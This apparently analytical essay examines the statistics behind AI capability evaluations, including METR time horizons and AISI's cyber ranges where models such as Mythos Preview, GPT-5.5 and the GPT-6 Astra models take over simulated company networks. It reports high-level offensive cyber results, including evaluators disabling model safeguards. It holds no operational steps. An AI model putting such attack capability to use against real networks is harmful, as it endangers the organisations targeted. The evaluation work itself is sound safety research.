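Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6's drops by 40%, almost all of it due to RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The high scores seem legitimate, since Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. Even so, the comparison between the two models depends heavily on these few tasks. If Opus 4.5's horizon is taken as about 5 hours, Opus 4.6's is about 2.4 times as long on the full suite but only about 1.4 times as long on the private tasks.

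*How to game the METR plot* had earlier pointed out that the original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. It argued that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR agrees that the selection of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, but replies that its intervals already include it, often as a factor of two in each direction. The intervals account for chance in the selection of tasks, but because they are calculated by redrawing the existing tasks, they can't show how a model would do on kinds of work that the suite lacks, or correct for a developer who trains for the kinds that it has.

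METR also compared how well the curves predict new results. It left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked its predictions for the missing family. The version with one slope for all AI models did best on both of METR's measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian found the same using twelve measures, with the shared slope beating METR's standard method on eleven.

### The 50% and 80% criteria

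One could argue that the shortage of long tasks affects only the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is little more than an hour, and the suite has many more tasks of about that length. On this view, METR could keep ranking the leading models by their 80% horizons for some time.

Two models can have the same 50% horizon but different 80% horizons. Suppose both have a 50% horizon of 8 hours, but one has a slope of 0.6 and the other a slope of 1. Their 80% horizons are then 48 minutes and 2 hours, and the first model fails one-hour tasks twice as often as the second (22% of the time against 11%). A model can also lead on the 50% horizon and trail on the 80% horizon. When METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5, that model had the longest 50% horizon on record, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR attributed this to a flatter curve, caused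 by Opus 4.5's unusually good performance on longer tasks.

The argument's weakness is that METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. It reads both horizons off one curve with two parameters, so better results on long tasks can flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks. The 80% horizon is also more sensitive to the choice of curve than the 50% horizon. If a slope shared by all models predicts results best, the data do little to support treating the models' slopes as different. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both horizons rank the models in the same order. In that case, a reversal between 27 and 32 minutes is more likely to be noise than a real difference in reliability.

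Even stricter success criteria are not yet feasible. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

For risk assessment, the right success threshold depends partly on whether someone can check the model's work and try again. Attempts at the same task are not independent, so retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If attempts were independent, four with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 94% of the time, and a 50% horizon would be worrying enough. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help with the mixed third but, on this evidence, hardly at all with the third it always failed, so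 a 50% horizon partly reflects what share of tasks a model can do at all.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Cotra notes that long tasks more often have estimates than timings. The longest tasks in the suite probably also include some that METR has rated too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

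To estimate the size of the effect, METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This produced the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table above. METR considers the method very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%. A cruder check suggests a smaller effect. When METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, recent 50% horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some models stayed above 8 hours. Their long horizons therefore don't depend on a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

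Another error makes the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that many people failed or gave up on can look shorter than it is. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the models' intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than the horizon of any one model.

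Errors of this kind often shift several models' results in the same direction, so they matter less when comparing two models than when deciding whether either can do a day's work. But METR found that its correction for noise made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so a comparison between an older model and a newer one could still change.

A deeper objection is that a task that takes people longer may not be harder for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models and comparing it with human time. The two were closely related overall, but difficulty for the AI models hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are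 tenfold increases. Two older models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes may have been almost equally capable.

Above 30 minutes the relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which supports using hours to compare more recent models. The check did not cover tasks longer than those in the suite, and Nguyen and Fithian recommend repeating it as evaluators add longer ones. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The people METR timed had no prior knowledge of the project, and METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours. METR also reports that AI agents do worse on messier work.

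### The November 2026 update

Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to the original series. In May, METR's list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Readers therefore could not use the series to check whether GPT-5.5 had tied with Mythos Preview.

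METR published its next results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in the previous suite, so the new tasks extend the range that METR can measure, but "about a working week" is too coarse to rank the models it covers.

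METR also tested work that requires judgement. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Models still have plenty of room to improve on these tests, but the tests depend on human scoring, and two models with the same broad rating could still differ considerably. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

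How far the longer horizons carry over to real work is disputed. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections come from a separate capability index, not METR's own measurements of those models, so the ratios reflect both errors in the projection and the difference between test tasks and real ones.

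METR has also begun to look for the effects of AI inside a developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company, to which METR had extensive access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't use that evidence to compare Anthropic's models with anyone else's.

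## The Last Ones: ties from ten attempts

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tied on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Each took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. METR had run short of tasks that the best models fail, but AISI's test left both models plenty of room to do better. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model was stronger.

The tie mattered because Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to a small group of users, while anyone could use GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Their argument requires the models to be about equal, and failing to find a difference between them doesn't establish that.

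### The simulated network

The Last Ones is a cyber range with about 20 hosts in four subnets. The model starts without credentials and must carry out a 32-step attack that ends in full control of the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI stops each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

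The network is an easier target than most real ones. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route through it. A full solve therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access. AISI says it can't tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended one.

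An advantage of the planted route for measurement is that every step is possible. Several models have completed all 32 steps, so the full score is achievable in practice, and faulty items can't explain a tie below it.

### Three solves each

AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April. The model was the first to solve the range, and it completed an average of 22 steps over its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

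Sources differ on the count for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives 3 solves in 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a report on AISI's first test of the model, gives 2, with both models averaging around 22 steps. The two counts may be for different versions, since The Decoder later labelled the model on AISI's May chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". AISI itself calls the model only GPT-5.5, and this section uses the May count of 3.

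After the April report, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later saved state of the same model, which solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts. So GPT-5.5 tied with the first checkpoint and scored below the second. The newer checkpoint also solved AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before.

The models were close on shorter tests too. AISI has 95 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to find hidden text. On the hardest of the four levels, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 68.6%. The Decoder also reports 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four scores are multiples of 1/105, which would fit 21 tasks at this level with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times out of 105 and Mythos Preview 72 times.

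A lead of three attempts in 105 is well within the margin of error. If the attempts were independent, a standard confidence interval for the difference would run from about 10 points in Mythos Preview's favour to about 15 in GPT-5.5's. AISI's April report had put Mythos Preview at 73% on expert tasks, above the score GPT-5.5 later got. That figure was later revised down by more than the gap between the models.

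AISI also found a tie on the six tasks in its narrow cyber suite that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted a tight token cap. Because both models reached the maximum score, more attempts at these tasks would probably never separate them, but more attempts at The Last Ones could, since each model failed seven times out of ten there.

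### What ten attempts can support

For 3 solves in 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. A model at the low end would take over the network about once in 15 attempts, and one at the high end about two times in three.

A score of 3 out of 10 is weak evidence of a model's true success rate, because very different rates could easily produce it. A model with a true rate of 30% gets exactly 3 out of 10 about 27% of the time. The figure is about 13% for a true rate of 15% and about 12% for a true rate of 50%. Two models could therefore tie at 3 even if one was more than three times as reliable as the other.

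Exact intervals are wider than they need to be. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several kinds of interval on simulated test results for which they knew the true pass rate. The textbook formula did badly on small samples, and even with 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Exact 95% intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well for small counts, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a prior (how plausible each rate was considered before the test). For 3 solves in 10, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%, and the Bayesian one, with a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, runs from 11% to 61%. Either is about nine points narrower than the exact interval,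 but still too wide to make the tie informative.

The newer checkpoint's 6 solves are harder to interpret. The exact interval for its solve rate, 26% to 88%, overlaps heavily with the interval for 3 solves. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, so a difference at least this large would be unremarkable if the two checkpoints were equally good. But the Bayesian comparison that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, with the same flat prior for each checkpoint, gives a probability of about 90% that the newer one has the higher solve rate. The two results are compatible because the evidence favours the newer checkpoint but is too weak to rule out chance.

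The Cooling Tower results also suggest that the newer checkpoint is stronger, since the first checkpoint couldn't complete that range. AISI is probably right about this, but The Last Ones alone would not have shown it. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

The tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was stagnation rather than saturation, and the small number of attempts is enough to explain it. The token limit may also have constrained both models, since Mythos Preview was still completing steps when its attempts ended.

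### Partial credit by steps

Counting full solves is a crude way to measure performance on a 20-hour attack, because a model that completes 31 steps scores the same as one that completes none. AISI therefore also reports the average number of steps completed, which distinguishes between models that never finish.

AISI and CAISI used this measure in July 2026 in their joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports one solve in ten attempts. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the leading US models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Refusals probably don't explain the gap, because the evaluators had turned off the US models' safeguards and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

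The same assessment reports that the best models in earlier tests had solved the range 6 and 7 times out of ten. On solves alone, Kimi K3's difference from a model with 6 falls just short of significance (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.06), while its difference from a model with 7 is significant (p ≈ 0.02). The gap of 11.5 steps is easier to interpret.

However, the average can leave out as much information as it gives. The last column of this table is calculated from the published averages and solve counts.

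| Model | Full solves in 10 attempts | Exact 95% interval for solve rate | Average steps, all attempts | Average steps, failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (first checkpoint) | 3 | 7–65% | 22 | about 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7–65% | about 22 | about 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 0.3–45% | 17 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0–31% | 16 | 16 |

Kimi K3 has a higher average than Opus 4.6 only because of its one full solve. In its other nine attempts, it got slightly less far than Opus 4.6. Which of the two is more dangerous depends on whether an attacker can tolerate nine failures. The average can't show this, because an average of 22 steps could come from ten attempts that all stopped at step 22, or from six full solves and four attempts that stopped early.

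Step counts are also less precise than they look. The steps form a chain, so ten attempts at 32 steps give ten observations, not 320, and those ten vary a lot. If three of Mythos Preview's attempts reached step 32 and the average was 22, the standard deviation must have been at least 7 steps, even if all seven failed attempts ended at the same step. For two models with results like that, the 95% interval for the difference between their averages extends at least 6 steps in each direction. The tie at 22 steps therefore also means only that no difference was found. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models is nearly twice that margin.

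AISI's charts don't show this uncertainty. The shaded band around each model's curve runs from its worst attempt to its best. More attempts can only widen that band, whereas they generally narrow a confidence interval. The number of attempts also differs between models. For some older models, AISI made 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million.

Some steps in a chain are harder than others, and one difficult step can stop several models at the same place. This happened on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview both got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the control system, so their shared failure doesn't show which is better at attacking control systems.

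Partial credit is still much better than none when models are far from finishing. The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model gets credit for each milestone on the way to exploiting a software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. If the evaluators had counted only that milestone, Kimi K3 would have tied at zero with any model too weak to begin.

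### HiBayES and what it borrows

Long agent tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators often have a handful of attempts at some tasks and many at others. *HiBayES*, a 2025 paper by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI, offers a statistical method for such data. The method is intended to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

HiBayES uses hierarchical Bayesian models. Evaluation results come in layers, with attempts inside tasks, tasks inside subject areas, and subject areas inside a model's overall performance. A simple version with one layer of groups looks like this:

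solves in group j ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = θⱼ

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here nⱼ is the number of attempts in group j, pⱼ is the model's true pass rate there, and θⱼ is that rate in log odds, the scale IRT also uses for ability. The last line assumes that the θⱼ values scatter around a common average μ with a spread of σ. The software estimates the pass rates, μ and σ together, so results in one group affect the estimates for the others.

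This method, called partial pooling, moves a group's estimate closer to the average when the group has few attempts, because an extreme result from, for example, five attempts is probably partly luck. With thousands of attempts, the estimate stays close to the group's own pass rate. The size of the shift also depends on σ. If the groups clearly differ, σ is large and the estimates hardly move.

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. It solved 47% of the coding items and 84% of the reasoning items. Averaging all the items together gives 78%, mainly because most of them are reasoning items. The hierarchical model weights the two subjects equally and puts overall performance midway between the two scores, with a wide interval because they differ so much.

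In an example closer to The Last Ones, the team ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, with ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, a model succeeded either every time or never. The ordinary binomial model fits such results poorly because it doesn't give each task its own pass rate. A beta-binomial model does, and it fitted the results much better. The team recommends it for agent evaluations.

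If a model always gets the same result on a task, repeating the attempt adds no information. By that standard, The Last Ones was unusually informative for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, with a solve rate near 30%. Such middling rates were rare on GAIA, and they leave room for a better model to score visibly higher.

HiBayES can't help much with a single range, though, because partial pooling improves the estimate for each group by using data from the others. The GAIA example had few observations per task but 11,650 in all. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses a related method, a mixture of beta distributions, to estimate one system's performance from 5 trials per task. Its estimates closely match the results from 80 trials, but the method relies on having a collection of tasks.

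AISI could pool results from the range with results from its capture-the-flag challenges, but it would have to assume that skill at isolated challenges predicts skill at long attacks, which the range is partly meant to test. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 tied on the challenges, pooling would also move their estimates for the range closer together.

The prior can do the same. In the team's comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, the prior for the spread between models has a scale of 0.1 in log odds. With a spread of that size, two models near 50% would typically differ by about 3 percentage points. The comparison used thousands of items, so the data easily outweighed the prior, and the method found the same two differences as conventional tests. With ten attempts per model, a prior this narrow would largely determine the result. In response to the general worry about priors, Luettgau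 and colleagues argue that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them. They also recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the statistical model.

Their rule for declaring two models equal is more of a problem. They compare the models' 95% intervals and call the models different if the intervals don't overlap, and equivalent if one lies entirely inside the other. Any other overlap is inconclusive. The team presents this rule as an advantage over conventional tests, which can't provide evidence of equality.

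Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would count as equivalent if the rule were applied to The Last Ones alone with a flat prior, because each solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts and their intervals are identical. But each interval runs from about 11% to 61%, so one model's true rate could be near 11% and the other's near 61%. If GPT-5.5 had solved the range twice, as the press first reported, the intervals would overlap only partly, and this difference of one attempt in twenty would change the result to "inconclusive".

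The rule can also call two models equivalent mainly because one of them had so few attempts. Suppose an evaluator ran another model 100 times and it succeeded 45 times. Its interval, about 35% to 55%, would fit inside the interval for 3 out of 10, so the rule would call the models equivalent. An agreed margin, as in an ordinary equivalence test, avoids this because a wide interval then counts against equivalence.

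### NIST AI 800-3 and networks in general

An evaluator using HiBayES still has to decide what to estimate. The goal might be to learn how often GPT-5.5 would solve The Last Ones, or how often it would take over small company networks of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, and the second generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in the set.

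The same data can give a precise estimate of benchmark accuracy but an imprecise estimate of generalized accuracy. Suppose a model attempts 21 tasks five times each and, as on most of GAIA, passes each task either always or never. If it passes 15 tasks, its benchmark accuracy is 71.4% with almost no uncertainty. The 105 attempts give no more information about generalized accuracy than 21 would, and the textbook interval extends about 19 percentage points in each direction. A second model that reliably passes 14 of those tasks is worse on this benchmark but may be just as good on similar tasks.

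Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three public benchmarks. In its announcement of the report, NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report a single average without saying which accuracy they mean. If they use the usual formula based on the number of questions, their interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore appear to tie on a fixed test even when their benchmark accuracy differs significantly.

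For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues also use generalized linear mixed models. These estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as IRT does, and treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. When the assumptions hold, the estimates are close to the simple averages but the intervals are narrower, so fewer real differences are mistaken for ties.

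The method also separates variation caused by differences between questions from variation caused by inconsistent answers to the same question. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, the models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. To estimate general ability more precisely from the table problems, adding new questions would therefore help more than repeating the old ones.

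The Last Ones is one item, so AISI can't make this division however many attempts it runs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) leaves the range out of its task-by-task analysis because it is a single long task. AISI also doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons, since it had only two of them in May. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved one of the two three times and never completed the other, which suggests that results vary widely between networks.

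Even with many ranges, using a mixed model would require them to be something like a random sample of the networks an attacker might face. AISI's ranges aren't, because its experts built them with a planted route and without defenders. A statistical model fitted to such networks can't predict what happens when someone is monitoring the network. AISI wrote in April that environments without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models, and that it was planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

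## Zero Energy: perfect scores with different times and costs

In December 2026, two OpenAI models tied with perfect scores on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both solved the range in every run they completed. Unlike the tie on The Last Ones, this one left neither model room to improve its score. AISI did find large differences in how long the two models took and how much their runs cost.

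### A network without a planted route

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections such as a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines.

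Each model started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI told the model to take administrative control of the research systems and gave it no other guidance.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for models to find. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team writes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the aim is to test whether a model can discover an attack path by itself. The lack of a planted route makes the test more realistic, but it also makes a score of zero harder to interpret. Until a model gets in, nobody knows whether the network can be broken into, and two models of very different ability could tie at zero because the task is impossible. The Astra models showed that the network can be broken into.

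They did so the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

### Two perfect scores

| Model | Solves | Exact 95% interval for solve rate | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
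| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | | |

The intervals are much narrower than those for 3 solves in 10, but they still allow for some difference in reliability. A model that fails one run in ten would get 12 out of 12 about 28% of the time. To show that a model fails less than 5% of the time, AISI would need 72 solves in a row. At the median costs, that would cost about $12,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $31,000 for GPT-6 Astra, which a government institute could afford. But the extra runs would only establish how reliably the models can break into this one network.

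GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it. Leaving the run out is reasonable if the model did nothing to cause the problem. Counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval to 62%, and the difference from 12 out of 12 would still be far from significant. Leaving it out may make GPT-6 Astra's median time look slightly shorter, because slow runs are more likely to be interrupted by an outage.

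### Whether time and cost measure the same capability

GPT-6 Astra's median solve took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's and cost 2.6 times as much. Times also varied a lot between runs of the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, both roughly a third of the model's median.

The difference between the medians is probably still real. If the fastest of twelve runs takes about a third of the median time, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two medians is roughly 1.4 to 5.4. This estimate assumes that both models' run times are lognormal (their logarithms form a bell curve) with the same spread. It is only a rough guide, because it infers the spread from a single run.

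Cost also adds little evidence beyond time here, because the two models cost nearly the same per hour. Median cost divided by median time is about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 an hour for GPT-6 Astra.

A faster solve arguably reflects more of the same capability. A model that recognises dead ends sooner will finish sooner and, under a strict time limit, succeed more often. The tie at 100% therefore depends on how long AISI let the models work. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved the range at least half the time and GPT-6 Astra at most half the time.

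Results from AISI's earlier tests weaken the argument. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through their developers. On The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It then kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and stalled, while Opus 4.6 continued, so efficiency on the early steps did not predict which model would get further.

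Cost can be even more misleading. AISI compared pairs of models on shorter tasks that both solved every time, which makes the comparison fair because neither model's average cost leaves out failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost $0.28. Yet V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models.

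Most of that ratio comes from prices. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, a ratio of about 71 to 1. If the shorter tasks involved a similar mix of tokens, V4-Pro used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5 to solve them.

Running time has a similar weakness, since it depends on the hardware running the model and how quickly the simulated machines respond. Token counts avoid both problems, though a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. It removes the effect of prices by assuming the same price per token for both models. Under that assumption, GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's,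 and it also succeeded more often.

Speed and cost also matter for reasons unrelated to measuring ability. Almost any criminal group could afford either $168 or $429 to attack one network, so the difference hardly affects who could carry out such an attack. It would matter more to someone attacking hundreds of networks. Speed could matter even in a single attack if the network had defenders, because they would have more time to notice an intruder who needs 43 hours than one who needs 15.

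### From no solves to all solves

GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI used as a control, failed every attempt on Zero Energy, although The Decoder reported in July that the model had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Even two failures in two attempts would differ significantly from 12 solves in 12 runs (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.01). But the result only sets a minimum for the gap in ability. If GPT-5.6 Sol made ten attempts and failed them all, its solve rate could still be as high as 31%, while GPT-6 Astra's could be as low as 72%. In the one-parameter IRT model, these rates are about 1.7 units of ability apart. The true gap could be that small or many times larger. More runs with the same outcome would raise the minimum but wouldn't set a maximum.

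In IRT terms, Zero Energy gave little information about any of the three models, because it was far too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy for the other two. The older ranges gave more information, because the best models AISI tested on them in spring solved them only some of the time, and AISI could also count completed steps. Counting steps is harder on a network with no planted route, because there is no fixed list of them.

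A model's score can jump from none to all after a much smaller change in the underlying skill. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one. It will complete all 30 about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the attack 74% of the time, and at 99.9% it will do so 97% of the time. Real attacks are more forgiving because a model can retry a failed step, but small gains in reliability still add up over a long task.

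The jump could also have come from one obstacle. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. If every workable route into the network required this kind of original research, a model that could not do it would always fail, however good it was at everything else. A single solve rate can't show which explanation is right, so an evaluator would have to check where GPT-5.6 Sol got stuck and whether it was the same place each time.

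Irregular's results for the same two models suggest a less abrupt change. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges that involve attacking real software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The increase is large and clearly significant, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 31 percentage points. A model's score can rise gradually across many tasks of varied difficulty, whereas its score on a single task can stay at zero for several generations of models and then reach the maximum within one.

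### Missing defenders and a setup error

Several features of the test made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-defended network. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with them. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to the intrusion. One set of built-in Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

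AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without breaking into the outer machines first. The perfect scores therefore don't show that the models could have got through the whole network as AISI had designed it. Without the mistake, the range would have been at least as hard, and the Astra models might not have tied.

Other features may have made the range harder than a typical target. Zorz notes that it was small, with no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that accumulate in real organisations. It also ran entirely on the company's own machines. Most organisations now rely on cloud services, so the result may not carry over to them in either direction. AISI says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' performance.

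These caveats matter more for the tie than for the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which still holds if all three models faced the same network. Active defenders would have made the range harder and might have turned GPT-6.2 Astra's speed advantage into a higher solve rate.

Whether the Astra models meet OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability doesn't depend on which one is stronger. OpenAI rates a model as Critical if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, as "High". AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. Two models can differ greatly in ability and still both be above a threshold, so a test near that threshold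 can support the rating even if it can't rank them.

The result also mattered to defenders. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that the progress of frontier models changes their risk calculus. That advice would also be the same whichever Astra model was stronger.

### Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its assessment, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests: FrontierCyber; CyScenarioBench, which has ten long attack scenarios; and 22 narrower Atomic Challenges in three categories. The table also includes AISI's result for the same two models.

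| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 |
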